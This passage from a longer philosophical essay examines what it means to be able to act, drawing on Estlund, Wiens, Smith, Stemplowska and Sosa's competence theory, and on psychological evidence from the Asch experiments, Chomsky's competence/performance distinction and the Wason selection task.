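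Estlund's condition is too easy to meet when success consists largely in not giving up. Suppose someone bets that she can keep her hand in ice water for five minutes. Anyone who puts a hand in and does not give up will succeed, so his account implies that almost everyone can do it. It does not distinguish a person who lasts the five minutes from one who always pulls out after twenty seconds, however much she wants to win. Estlund could say that the second person was unable to continue if she fainted or her hand jerked out by reflex, but she may pull out just because it hurts too much. Wiens's verdict on Claudia is plausible because writing a book partly depends on this kind of endurance.

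It is harder to tell whether Claudia lacks the ability. Wiens accepts that someone who can write a book may still fail most of the time. For illustration, he counts Claudia as able if, in 75 per cent of the possible worlds in which she makes repeated good-faith attempts, she finishes a book once in every 25 attempts. If her attempts in one of those worlds are independent, she has about an 82 per cent chance (0.96⁵) of failing five times in a row. A few abandoned books are therefore weak evidence that she cannot write one, unless we know that the same despair would return every time.

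### Smith's rational capacities

If Claudia gives up on her book while still thinking that she should finish it, her failure looks like weakness of will. Michael Smith (2003) tried to explain how weakness differs from compulsion. *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will* (Cohen and Handfield 2010) describes the two capacities he relies on. One is the capacity to form the beliefs that the evidence supports, including beliefs about what one should do. The other is the capacity to desire what one believes to be right.

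Smith applies these to the philosopher Gary Watson's example of a woman who takes a drink she should not take. If she is reckless, she has the capacity to judge correctly that she should not drink but does not use it. If she is weak, she judges correctly and is capable of desiring accordingly, but fails to. If she is compulsive, she judges correctly but lacks the capacity to desire accordingly. She takes the drink in every case, so an observer cannot tell from a single evening which description is right.

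Smith's answer is to look at what she would do in a range of similar situations, keeping fixed the features of her that are supposed to give her the capacity and varying other details. If she would have refused the drink in many of these situations, she had the capacity to refuse and failed to use it. If she would have given in almost every time, she lacked it.

Suppose Lehrer's guest thinks that she ought to take a red candy because refusing would hurt her host. If she would refuse in nearly all similar cases, such as with a different host, with a smaller bowl or when she is hungrier, she lacks the capacity to desire a red candy when she thinks she should take one, and her refusal is compulsive. By contrast, Bill probably takes his rubbish out when the evening is dry or his neighbour is watching. If he agrees that he should always do it, he is weak on the evenings when he doesn't. A person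 with a phobia of spiders has the capacity if she usually gets past a spider when she needs to, even if she sometimes runs away, but lacks it if she almost always runs away.

The result depends on which possibilities count as similar. The guest would take a green candy, but that is irrelevant because her aversion is to red ones. The verdict about Bill is less secure. If we hold his laziness fixed at its strength on a wet Tuesday night, he may leave the rubbish in the kitchen every time, which would make him seem as compulsive as the guest. To apply his test, Smith needs a reason to vary Bill's mood but not the guest's aversion. The same problem arises in choosing the conditions C in the schema.

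Cohen and Handfield add that someone must not only do the right thing in many possibilities, but also do it in the right way. They imagine a man who has learned to recite pi to 167 decimal places and enters a competition. A nervous benefactor has implanted a device that takes over his vocal cords and makes him say the digits. He recites every digit correctly, but he is not exercising his capacity to do so.

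They also argue that Smith's account needs a third capacity, which they call resolve, for maintaining an intention after making a decision. In their example, Rosemary believes that she should not have an abortion but decides to have one. At the clinic she changes her mind because she is afraid of the pain. She does what she thought best, but she seems weak-willed because she could not keep to her decision. Resolve also fits Claudia's case better than Smith's two capacities do. She judges that she should write a book and repeatedly decides to, so if she lacks a capacity, it is probably resolve.

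### Stemplowska's incentives

Zofia Stemplowska of Oxford judges motivation by how people respond to incentives. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, begins by adapting Estlund's example of dancing like a chicken, imagining that she would have to do it in front of her students. The dance is easy, so it seems feasible for her even if nothing could induce her to do it. But she thinks that some people are genuinely unable to motivate themselves, and that Wiens's good-faith test does not identify them. If an attempt is in good faith whenever the agent thinks it is, people can deceive themselves about how hard they are resisting a pleasant temptation. Requiring visible sacrifices does not solve the problem, because we can always reasonably ask whether someone who made all of them was still just unwilling.

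Stemplowska proposes that an action is feasible if some incentive would make the agent try it and be likely to succeed. The incentive can be one that nobody could offer, such as immortality or eternal beauty. If such an incentive exists, the agent was merely unwilling. Suppose a woman cannot make herself approach a spider on an ordinary day but would do so if her child's happiness depended on it. Stemplowska concludes that approaching the spider was feasible on the ordinary day too, but not worth the distress. Following the philosopher G. A. Cohen, she distinguishes how difficult an action is from how costly it is. Kissing a frog is costly because it is disgusting, but it is not difficult.

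Some people would still count as unable. Stemplowska thinks someone close to dying of exhaustion usually reaches a point where no reward could motivate her to stay awake. This case is an extreme version of the one where the exhausted pianist is offered a higher fee.

On this account, Bill can take out his rubbish, because a modest sum of money would get him to do it. Lehrer's story leaves open whether the guest would take a candy to save her child's life. If she would, she was unwilling to take one rather than unable, and the conditional analysis correctly implies that she can. If she would not do it for anything, taking one is not feasible for her, and Lehrer's counterexample succeeds. The same distinction applies to phobias, and Stemplowska accepts that many clinical cases will turn out to be unwillingness.

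A guest might refuse red candies on every ordinary occasion and take one only to save a life. Stemplowska says that taking one is feasible for her, but by Smith's test she lacks the capacity if we consider only occasions like the actual one. A host who wants to know what she will do at dinner should go by the ordinary occasions. Someone who wants to know what she would do in an emergency learns more from how she responds to incentives.

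As in the animal experiments, failure is harder to interpret than success. Stemplowska includes incentives that nobody could offer, so no actual series of refusals can prove that an act is infeasible. Critics found a similar fault in Macphail's appeal to contextual variables. Success can also mislead, because an enormous reward might weaken the guest's aversion instead of giving her a reason to overcome it. The reward would then have given her the ability to take the candy, much as the extra pictures probably taught Wright's pigeons the matching rule.

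Another difficulty is that people may refuse every reward because they think an act is wrong. Stemplowska hopes that no incentive could make her readers commit murder, but they are still able to. She therefore also counts an action as feasible when some incentive would work on the agent if she did not think the action was wrong. Stemplowska thinks phobias constrain people, whereas their convictions express who they are. In *Moral incapacity*, Bernard Williams (1995) makes a similar distinction but still calls it an incapacity when someone's convictions rule out an act. When we say approvingly that someone is incapable of betraying a friend, we are describing her character. Williams adds that this kind of incapacity can also be a failing, such as feebleness.

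Stemplowska's exception covers only moral and ethical convictions. In the published version of *Feasibility* (2016), she considers someone who cares about one thing so completely that no incentive could make her give it up. Stemplowska accepts that stopping is not feasible for this person, although the person seems merely unwilling. She also rejects Estlund's view that people who genuinely cannot motivate themselves may still be able to act. In *The incentives account of feasibility* (2021), Stemplowska repeats that Estlund's view is too permissive and concludes that some of the moral requirements he accepts do not hold.

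### Whether an excuse requires inability

Whether the guest is able to take the candy matters partly because people often excuse themselves by saying "I couldn't". The Principle of Alternative Possibilities (PAP) states that someone is morally responsible for what she did only if she could have done otherwise. Storrs-Fox (2025) argues in *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP* that such excuses do not support the principle, although they seem to.

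In one of his examples, somebody secretly puts a drug in Krishani's coffee that slows her reactions, and she hits a pedestrian because she is unable to brake in time. In another version, the drug leaves her able to brake in time but slightly raises the risk that she will fail, and this time it makes her fail. She seems equally blameless in both versions, although in the second she was able to avoid the pedestrian. He thinks she is excused because the drug *impelled* her to hit the pedestrian. He suggests that someone is impelled when what she does fails to manifest what she cares about. Citing Chisholm and Lehrer, he adds that the drug might impel her by preventing her from trying to brake.

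This suggests that we can excuse the guest without deciding whether she is able to take the candy. If she wants to please her host and only the aversion stops her, her refusal does not reflect what she cares about. Bill does not have this excuse, because he leaves his rubbish in the kitchen out of greater concern for his comfort than for taking it out. Claudia's case is less clear, since she cares about her book but may also care about avoiding rejection.

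Storrs-Fox sets aside arguments for PAP that rely on "ought" implying "can", a principle that Estlund and Wiens both assume. Even if he is right about excuses, what Janna and Maggie ought to do may still depend on what they can do.

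## A good driver who is asleep, drunk or on ice

Lehrer's guest never tries to take a red candy, but a driver may try hard to get home and still end up in a ditch because she has been drinking or the road is icy. The American philosopher Ernest Sosa developed an account of competence that separates these two causes and also covers tiredness, which the schema did not.

Sosa needed the account for his theory of knowledge. He is a founder of virtue epistemology, which evaluates mainly people and communities, focusing on their intellectual virtues and vices (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Virtue Epistemology*). Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A belief can be true through competence or luck, just as a shot can hit the target through either, and it is knowledge only if it is true through competence. Sosa therefore had to say what a competence consists of and when someone has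 one.

### Seat, shape and situation

Carter's *Virtue Epistemology, Enhancement and Control* quotes Sosa's example of driving. The *seat* is the lasting skill in the driver's brain, nervous system and body, which she keeps even when asleep or drunk. Her *shape* is good if she is awake, sober and alert. The *situation* includes the road surface and the lighting. Sosa calls the seat the innermost competence. A driver who is also in good shape has the inner competence, and if the situation is good too, she has the complete competence.

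| Driver | Road | Innermost competence | Inner competence | Complete competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, sober and alert | Dry and well lit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skilled, sober and alert | Icy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Skilled, but drunk or asleep | Dry and well lit | Yes | No | No |
| Skilled, but drunk or asleep | Icy | Yes | No | No |
| Never learned to drive | Any | No | No | No |

A drunk driver has the same competences on a dry road as on an icy one, but sobering up would make her safe only on the dry road. Anyone deciding what to change should therefore consider her shape and her situation separately.

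Carter says that we find out whether she has the innermost competence by asking whether she would drive reliably enough if she were in proper shape and properly situated. We would not test her by depriving her of oxygen and putting her on a slick road. This follows the same schema, with the conditions C divided into those inside the driver and those outside her. She also keeps her complete competence if things could easily have gone wrong but did not. If someone at a party considered spiking her drink but decided against it, she is as competent on the way home as she would have been otherwise.

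Sosa mentions sleep and drunkenness together, but they prevent good driving in different ways. The drunk driver tries to stay in her lane and fails, but the sleeping driver is not trying to drive at all, so she meets neither condition in the schema's if-clause.

### Where tiredness belongs

Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling, in *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly*, accept that we could describe a drunk archer who misses every time as having lost his skill for the evening. But he needed years of training to acquire the skill and only has to sober up to get it back, which they think justifies treating shape as something between skill and situation. For much the same reason, Aristotle held that a builder keeps his art while he is resting.

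The example of the exhausted pianist raised the question of whether energy is one of the conditions for using a capacity or part of the capacity itself. In Sosa's terms, she keeps her innermost competence but lacks the inner one until she has slept. Energy is therefore a condition for using the innermost competence and a part of the inner one, and people who disagree about whether she "can play" tonight may just have different competences in mind.

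If we classify other limits by how someone could remove them, they do not all belong to shape. A night's sleep does not increase the number of bars a pianist can hold in memory, so this limit seems to belong to the seat. A driver who has twenty minutes for a half-hour journey is short of time, and this limit belongs to her situation because someone else set the deadline. Some limits are harder to place, such as night vision that has worsened over ten years or the effects of a sedative taken every evening for months. Buhr and colleagues suggest that shape covers the internal conditions that *we* do not count as necessary for having the competence, so we still have to decide which conditions to count.

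We also have to decide how rested a driver must be to be in proper shape. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, Sosa argued in 2010 that the conditions in which a society values good performance help determine which shapes and situations matter. Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, notes that we do not expect a good driver to cope with a hurricane. But we may well expect a lorry driver to be safe in her eighth hour at the wheel, and expect less of someone who drives only to the shops. The same tiredness could then count as proper shape for the lorry driver and poor shape for the shopper. On Sosa's account, tiredness is a matter of shape, and a society's interests help decide how much of it to allow for, but he does not specify the amount.

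Sosa also limits how far someone can improve her shape. He says the dispositions of the cyclist Lance Armstrong and the baseball player Alex Rodriguez were no longer competences once drugs had enhanced them. Carter takes this to exclude drugs that raise people well above normal healthy functioning, but not caffeine or a medicine that restores them to it. This helps explain the case of the pianist who would play for forty hours if she had unlimited stamina. Stamina so far beyond the normal range does not count towards her skill, just as a sleepless night does not count against it.

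Carter thinks a complete ban on enhancement would be too strict. Modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, can improve the attention of healthy, well-rested people, and they seem to know at least some of what they work out while taking it. Carter proposes that they can have knowledge if their enhanced way of thinking still responds to reasons and is in a suitable sense their own.

### An accountant who cannot be bothered to check

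A driver in perfect shape on a dry road may not want to drive. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises Sosa's view of a competence as a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries. Trying only triggers it, so someone who does not try can still have the complete competence.

Suppose an accountant finds almost every mistake when she checks a set of accounts. One Friday afternoon she is alert and has good light and all the receipts. But she cannot be bothered to check, and she signs accounts with an error she would easily have found if she had checked. On Sosa's view, she has the complete competence to find the error but does not use it, because her laziness is a motivational defeater.

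Other virtue epistemologists would say that the accountant herself lacked something. Alfano's *Expanding the situationist challenge to reliabilism about inference* distinguishes reliabilists, who regard intellectual virtues as cognitive capacities, processes or dispositions, from responsibilists, who regard them as character traits connected with the love of truth and aversion to error. Linda Zagzebski, a responsibilist, holds in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996) that a virtue includes both a characteristic motivation and reliable success in achieving its aim. Jason Baehr likewise requires the virtuous inquirer to care about truth and understanding, and treats the skill that goes with a virtue as a separate dimension of it. On their views, an accountant who habitually cannot be bothered to check lacks the virtue of carefulness, however skilled she is. One lazy Friday would not show that she lacks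 it, because a virtue is a lasting trait and people sometimes act out of character.

If her employer now offers her £50 for every mistake she finds, and she immediately finds them all, that is good evidence that she was already competent, just as the rats' sudden improvement was evidence that they already knew the maze. She may still lack Zagzebski's virtue, since she may care only about the money. An apprentice who loves accuracy and checks everything, but misses half the mistakes, lacks the virtue too because he does not reliably succeed.

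The two views are useful for different predictions. A client who asks what the accountant would find if she checked needs to know how competent she is. A client whose accounts she has already signed also needs to know how often she checks. If she finds 95 per cent of mistakes when she checks but checks only two sets of accounts in five, she will find about 38 per cent of mistakes overall (0.95 × 0.4).

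It is not always clear whether someone has failed to try or failed to notice that she should. Sosa allows for this with a second-order competence, which Buhr and colleagues describe as the ability to judge one's chances of success from one's skill, shape and situation. A driver uses it when she realises that she has drunk too much and hands over her keys. Her decision not to drive shows good judgement about driving. An accountant who overlooks a suspiciously round figure has not decided against checking it, so a bonus for checking suspicious entries will not help her unless it also makes her look for them.

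### Whether ice takes away the ability to drive

Sosa says that a skilled, sober driver on ice lacks the complete competence to drive. Michael Fara, who analyses abilities as dispositions, would say that the ice may only mask her ability. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) illustrate masking with someone who can do a handstand. She does not lose this ability when she is drunk or on a shaky boat, although she would fall over if she tried a handstand then.

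Kadri Vihvelin treats drink and ice differently. According to Clarke's *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, what she calls a *narrow* ability is the necessary skill plus the physical and psychological capacity to use it. A *wide* ability also requires the means and the opportunity, with nothing external in the way. By this standard, a sober driver on ice lacks only the wide ability, like the pianist at a locked piano, while a driver who is drunk or fast asleep lacks both.

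Vihvelin's narrow ability is therefore close to Sosa's inner competence, and her wide ability is close to his complete competence. Vihvelin and Sosa may differ over fear. Clarke reports that a pathological fear can take away a narrow ability, so a skilled driver with a severe phobia of motorways may not have the narrow ability to drive on one. In Sosa's terms, the driver's phobia might put her in poor shape or just stop her from trying.

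In *Dispositional Abilities*, Whittle (2010) offers a way to decide whether a condition removes an ability or only masks it. Philosophers disagree about a poison that someone swallows with its antidote. Some say the poison is still disposed to kill people who swallow it and the antidote masks this disposition. Others, including David Lewis, prefer to say that a poison is disposed to kill people who swallow it *without the antidote*, so the conditions for killing were never met. Whittle thinks each side describes a different disposition. Particular circumstances can mask a general ability, which she calls "global", but not a fully "local" one, because its description already includes all the circumstances.

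The driver on ice therefore has a global ability to drive, which the ice masks, but lacks the local ability to drive on this ice. But a local ability does not guarantee success. Vetter and Jaster point out that someone may try to pick up a coin and drop it, and it would be odd to conclude that she was unable to pick it up. Whittle requires only that the agent would *standardly* succeed in the circumstances, so a driver who misjudges a bend on a dry road can still have had the local ability to take it.

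Gómez Alonso objects to treating surroundings as part of a competence. On that account, if the temperature drops below freezing while the driver waits at a red light, she seems to lose her complete competence without changing in any way. In his view, surroundings affect only whether people can exercise their competences, and our practical interests determine which surroundings we mention. This may be the better account of what a competence is, but a passenger deciding whether to get into the car needs to know about the ice either way.

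Vihvelin's definition of a disposition has a problem that bears directly on tiredness. Roughly, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if it has an internal property that, together with the stimulus, would cause the response in a suitable proportion of test cases in which the thing keeps the property for long enough. A test case is one without masks. Clarke replies that endlessly many things might mask a disposition, and that these may have nothing else in common. This makes it hard to define a test case without already mentioning the disposition.

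He also borrows the example of a soft-boiled egg, which would bounce if someone dropped it and it kept its shape. The definition therefore implies that the egg is disposed to bounce, although the fall would destroy its shape. The same reasoning seems to imply that a rested driver can drive for forty hours. She is alert when she sets out, and if she stayed that alert, she would drive safely the whole way. But driving wears down her alertness, much as the fall breaks the egg. For a long task, we therefore have to ask whether she would still be in proper shape near the end, not only at the start.

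Masks also vary in strength. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, compares glasses in thin and thick bubble wrap. When they fall, the first may crack and the second only chip, so a mask can weaken a manifestation without preventing it. One glass of wine may make a driver slower to brake, while six make her unable to stay on the road. Turyn thinks stress can also be a mask, as when someone overworked snaps at a colleague. In his view, a mask can excuse an agent only if she is not responsible for its presence. A paramedic who handcuffs himself to a streetlight so that he cannot save someone is still to blame for the death. By the same rule, being drunk cannot excuse a driver's crash if she chose to drink, but it may if somebody spiked her drink.

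### Moods and majorities

People seldom drive drunk or on ice, so these conditions give little reason to doubt that most drivers are competent. But situationists argue that small, everyday features of a situation influence people more than their character does. In *Expanding The Situationist Challenge To Responsibilist Virtue Epistemology* (2012), Mark Alfano applies this claim to responsibilism and argues that three claims cannot all be true: that many people know quite a bit, that knowledge is true belief acquired and retained through intellectual virtue, and that most people lack the virtues responsibilists describe. Olin and Doris make a similar argument about reliability in *Vicious minds* (2014). They claim that trivial differences in context cause unsettling variation in how well people think, so people may not be reliable enough to have intellectual virtues.

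In *Epistemic Situationism*, Alfano suggests that the traits that motivate us to find the truth are at best "local". Two of his examples, each corresponding to a well-known experiment, are creativity while in a good mood and intellectual courage when the people who disagree with us are not unanimous.

In 1987 Alice Isen and her colleagues gave students a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the candle to the wall so that it would not drip on the floor. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf. About 75 per cent of the students who had just watched a few minutes of comedy found it, compared with about 20 per cent of those who had watched a neutral film, but the groups were small. In 2008 Matthijs Baas and his colleagues combined 102 results on mood and creativity from many different tasks. Comparing positive with neutral moods, they found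 an average correlation with creativity of only 0.15, which means that mood accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in creativity. Mood seems to matter, but far less than Isen's first result suggests.

In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Each student answered after several people who were secretly working for Asch and who all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. In those rounds the students gave the wrong answer about 37 per cent of the time, whereas people who judged the lines alone were wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. About a quarter of the students never went along with the majority. When one of the people working for Asch gave the right answers, the students made about a quarter as many errors.

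Later results varied. Perrin and Spencer reported in 1980 that British science and engineering students went along with the majority in only one of 396 trials. In 1996, Bond and Smith reviewed 133 such experiments from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. But Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in 2023 and found an error rate of 33 per cent, close to Asch's. When they paid participants for correct answers, the rate fell to 25 per cent.

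The Asch experiments pose little threat to Sosa's competences. The students could clearly compare lines, since people judging alone almost never made a mistake. Some told Asch afterwards that they had seen the right answer but had not wanted to stand out, so they were not trying to answer correctly. The effect of payment suggests that this lack of motivation caused at least some of the errors. Other students had begun to doubt their own eyes, and payment might not have helped them.

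Responsibilists have more to explain. A driver can blame the ice because a good driver is not expected to manage on every surface. But intellectual courage is a readiness to hold to the truth when other people disagree, so someone who lacks it cannot blame the disagreement. A responsibilist could reply that a unanimous group is like a hurricane, which even a courageous person need not withstand. This reply is less convincing because a quarter of Asch's students never gave in.

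Mood is a different kind of influence. Alfano thinks that moods and smells influence people without their noticing and without giving them any reason to act, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' discussion of another of his books, *Character as Moral Fiction*. The accountant could say that she wanted to go home, but Isen's students could not have cited a dull film as a reason for overlooking the box. The comedy may have made the other students try harder or made the unusual use of the box easier to see, and we cannot tell which from their success rate.

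Responsibilists can also respond to Alfano's three claims by rejecting the second. Baehr does not think that all knowledge requires virtues of character, since someone who sees the lights go out knows that they have gone out without any special love of truth. Zagzebski requires an *act* of intellectual virtue, which is roughly doing what a virtuous person would do, from the same motive, and reaching the truth as a result. People can perform such an act without having the settled virtue, as when a lazy accountant does one careful check because she wants to get it right. Alfano also considers the reply that the virtues are a reasonable ideal even if few people attain them. *When cognition turns vicious* (Samuelson and Church, 2015) examines how motivation affects biases in reasoning, which matters because responsibilists need people's concern for the truth to influence what they believe.

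Reliabilists could require less reliability, or they could narrow the conditions in which a competence must be reliable. Against the second strategy, Olin and Doris argue that a competence to solve problems in a good mood, when no majority disagrees, may be reliable but is hardly much of an intellectual achievement. A competence to solve them in any mood and any company would be more impressive, but few people may have it. Reliabilists can treat drunkenness as poor shape because most people are usually sober. They cannot easily treat a neutral mood that way, because it is an ordinary state for most people. Yet only about one in five of Isen's students in the neutral group saw what to do with the box.

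## Errors in reasoning tests

Since the 1960s psychologists have set people hundreds of short problems in logic and probability, and educated adults get many of them wrong in predictable ways. Some researchers concluded that people lack the capacity to reason well. Others replied that people have the capacity but something stops them from using it properly, and they explained this with a distinction from linguistics between competence and performance.

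### Sentences inside sentences

Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). A speaker's competence is her knowledge of her language, and her performance is how she uses it on a particular occasion. To describe competence, Chomsky imagined an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by limited memory, distraction, or shifts of attention and interest.

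Chomsky groups several kinds of defeater under performance. Losing interest is a motivational defeater, roadworks outside the window are a situational one, and limited memory is a resource limit. He could leave them together because he wanted to set them all aside. But to predict how much a listener will understand, we have to separate them, since a reward may bring back her interest but will not stop the roadworks or enlarge her memory.

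Three sentences show how a limited memory might hide competence:

- The key vanished.
- The key the porter hid vanished.
- The key the porter the pianist trusted hid vanished.

The second sentence inserts a clause after "the key", and the third inserts another after "the porter". Most English speakers understand the second immediately but lose track of the third. With a pencil, they can work out that the pianist trusted the porter, who hid the key, which vanished. On Chomsky's account, the rule that produces the second sentence also produces the third, and would produce sentences with ten clauses inside one another. Readers know the rule but cannot keep enough unfinished clauses in mind to apply it. In 1963 he and the psychologist George Miller compared this to multiplication. Someone who knows how to multiply can multiply only small numbers in her head, but can multiply larger ones on paper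 without learning any more arithmetic.

Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argued in 1999 that the limit on understanding nested clauses belongs to the language system. They trained a small neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many connections, to predict the next word in an artificial language with nested clauses. Its predictions got worse as the nesting got deeper, much as people's understanding does. The same connections stored what the network had learned and limited what it could process, so nobody could have enlarged its memory without changing its knowledge, as they could in a system with a list of rules and a separate memory. If people's language system works this way, the limit on nesting is part of their competence.

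Some evidence supports this. The third sentence requires a reader to remember only three nouns until their verbs appear. The lower estimate of short-term memory capacity in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* is about four items, so a shortage of space cannot be the whole explanation. English readers tend not to notice when such a sentence lacks a verb, as in "The key the porter the pianist trusted vanished". Shravan Vasishth and his colleagues found in 2010 that German readers do notice a missing verb in German, where subordinate clauses end with their verbs and readers often see several verbs in a row. The limit therefore seems to depend partly on practice with a particular language.

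A defender of Chomsky can answer that practice teaches readers to use a fixed memory more efficiently. Christiansen and Chater also have to explain why pencil and paper help. Readers seem to untangle the third sentence with the same rule they use effortlessly for the second. This counts against the possible reply that untangling a sentence on paper is a different skill from understanding one, the way long multiplication differs from mental arithmetic.

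### Wason's four cards

The best-known reasoning problem is the selection task, which the British psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter states a rule: *if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other*. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

The answer is A and 7. Only a card with an A on one side and a number other than 3 on the other would break the rule. The A might have the wrong number behind it, and the 7 might have an A behind it. The D cannot break the rule, which concerns only cards with an A. The 3 cannot break it either, because an A behind it would obey the rule and the rule doesn't apply to any other letter. Usually, fewer than one person in ten chooses the A and the 7. Most choose the A and the 3, or just the A.

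People do much better when the rule is about drinking. The cards now represent four customers in a bar and are labelled "beer", "soda", "16 years old" and "25 years old". The participant has to enforce the rule that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 18. Most people see that they have to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. These cards correspond to the A and the 7.

People who do well in the bar task may still lack the logic they need for the letters and numbers. The two tasks have the same logical form but may require different capacities. In the bar, the participant accepts the rule and looks for people who are breaking it, whereas with the letters she has to find out whether the rule is true. Leda Cosmides argued in 1989 that people have a specialised ability to detect cheats. If she is right, someone could do well in the bar without a general grasp of "if",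 just as Wright's pigeons could succeed after training with 152 pictures without having known the matching rule beforehand.

### Cohen and Stein on rational competence

Some psychologists drew a pessimistic conclusion from such errors. As *Reason and Rationality* describes it, ordinary people lack the underlying competence for many reasoning tasks, and rely instead on simple heuristics, or rules of thumb, that often mislead them. The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen replied in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981, reprinted in 2008) that no experiment could establish this. He pointed out that the students who make these mistakes in the laboratory are the same people who go on to run the sophisticated institutions of modern civilisation. His main argument was more abstract:

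1. Neither natural science nor mathematical proof can tell us what good reasoning is. We can justify a standard of reasoning only by showing that it fits together people's intuitions about which inferences are acceptable.
2. A psychological theory of reasoning competence has to account for the same intuitions, as a grammar accounts for speakers' judgements about sentences.
3. The correct standard of reasoning and people's competence must therefore agree.
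4. So when people make a mistake, the fault lies somewhere other than in their competence.

Cohen offered several other explanations for apparent errors. People might have the right competence but suffer from a cognitive illusion, which is how he explained errors in the selection task. They might lack education in statistics or science. Or the experimenter might be wrong about which answer is correct.

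Edward Stein criticised this argument in *Without Good Reason* (1996). He thinks the comparison with grammar fails at the third step. What English speakers know determines English grammar, so their competence could hardly be mistaken as a whole, but reasoning is about things outside the reasoner. In 1980 Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had given the example of gamblers who think a run of black makes red more likely. Cohen's method seems to make this a correct principle for those who still accept it after reflection, although their beliefs do not affect the roulette wheel. Stein therefore wants us to weigh our intuitions against mathematics, philosophy and science, and to revise them where necessary. The resulting standard may differ from what untrained people's competence allows.

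People do sometimes correct a theory because of their intuitions. Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, give the example of a woman who can repeatedly stake all her money on the toss of a fair coin. Heads triples the money and tails loses it. The expected value of each toss is one and a half times her stake, so to maximise expected value she should always play again. If she starts with £100, her expected wealth after ten tosses is about £5,770, but she has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of having nothing. Mathematicians eventually replaced expected value with expected utility, which allows for an extra pound being worth less to someone who already has many. Cohen is therefore right that intuitions count as evidence about how we should reason. But mathematicians kept some intuitions and rejected others when they adopted the new theory, so the correct standard can differ from everyone's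 untrained competence.

Stein also distinguishes performance errors, which are momentary lapses, from reasoning with the wrong principles, which produces systematic mistakes. On this definition, an experiment could show whether people's errors are lapses.

### Errors that go together

In 2000 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West published such a test. They considered four ways of explaining an error without calling people irrational. People might have had a momentary lapse, lacked the computational capacity for the problem, understood it differently from the experimenter, or given a right answer that the experimenter marked by the wrong standard. Daniel Kahneman, who discovered many of these errors, had joked that such explanations resemble a defence lawyer's pleas of temporary insanity, a difficult childhood, entrapment or judicial error. Stanovich and West wanted evidence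 that would limit which explanations could be used.

The first possible explanation for the errors is random lapses. Suppose every student can solve two problems but has a 30 per cent chance of a lapse on each. If the lapses are random, about 9 students in 100 will fail both (0.3 × 0.3), and a student who fails the first will be no more likely than anyone else to fail the second. If the same students tend to fail both, the number will be higher than 9, and random lapses cannot be the whole explanation.

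Stanovich and West gave reasoning tasks to about 180 students in one experiment and about 530 in another. For many of the tasks, students who did badly on one also tended to do badly on the others, with correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40. Stanovich and West also compared the results with the students' scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, which they used as a measure of cognitive ability. On every task in the table, students with higher SAT scores came closer to the answer that the experimenters considered correct.

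| Task | Correlation with SAT score |
|---|---|
| Judging whether an argument is valid, however believable its conclusion | 0.41 to 0.47 |
| Wason's selection task | 0.39 |
| Giving statistics more weight than one vivid case | 0.35 to 0.38 |
| Evaluating an argument regardless of one's own opinion | 0.36 to 0.37 |
| Judging from a table of figures whether two things are connected | 0.24 |
| Testing a hypothesis by changing one factor at a time | 0.22 |
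| Judging a bad decision no worse because things could easily have gone better | 0.21 |
| Judging a decision by what was known, not by how it turned out | 0.17 |

When Stanovich and West combined the seven tasks in the second experiment into one score, that score correlated 0.55 with the SAT, so the two shared about 30 per cent of their variation. Lapses that are equally likely to happen to everyone cannot explain this result, because they would have produced correlations close to zero. However, some people may be consistently more careless than others, and that could lower their scores on every task and on the SAT.

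A lack of interest could also make errors on different tasks correlate, since a student bored by the whole experiment will do badly on all of them. But most students presumably try hard on the SAT, because it helps decide which university they can attend. Boredom in the laboratory alone would therefore not explain why low SAT scores correlate with errors.

Cohen and Stein had sometimes included computational limits among performance errors. Stanovich and West separated them because a lapse is temporary, whereas a limit should cause the same difficulty when someone repeats the task next week. The distinction also matters for advice. A student who had a lapse should do the problem again, but there is little point in telling one with limited working memory to follow a method that needs more than she has. The best method for her may not be the one an ideal reasoner would use.

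The correlations suggest that computational limits contribute to many errors, but they do not show that most people cannot avoid them. On each problem, some students with SAT scores below the group average succeeded. Ability was also almost unrelated to overconfidence, another well-known bias. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and many reasoning tasks, so intelligence accounts for only about 4 to 12 per cent of the variation in performance. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne and colleagues, 2021) examines whether rationality is just fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems by reasoning. The measures are correlated, but not closely enough for one to replace the other.

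### Which answer is right

The main dispute about the selection task is whether choosing the A and the 3 is a mistake. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed in 1994 that people doing the task try to reduce their uncertainty about a general rule, and Pothos and Pleskac think this readily explains people's choices. Suppose you want to know whether water from an old well causes a rash. You could ask people with rashes whether they drank from it, or people without rashes. If few people have rashes and few drink from the well, nearly everyone without a rash will say they didn't drink from it, so you will usually learn more from people with rashes, who correspond to the 3.

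This advice is sensible for investigating a village, but less convincing when the experimenter says that the rule concerns only the four cards on the table, because turning over the 3 cannot then reveal a violation. People may still apply a way of reasoning that is useful in ordinary life to an artificial puzzle where it does not work.

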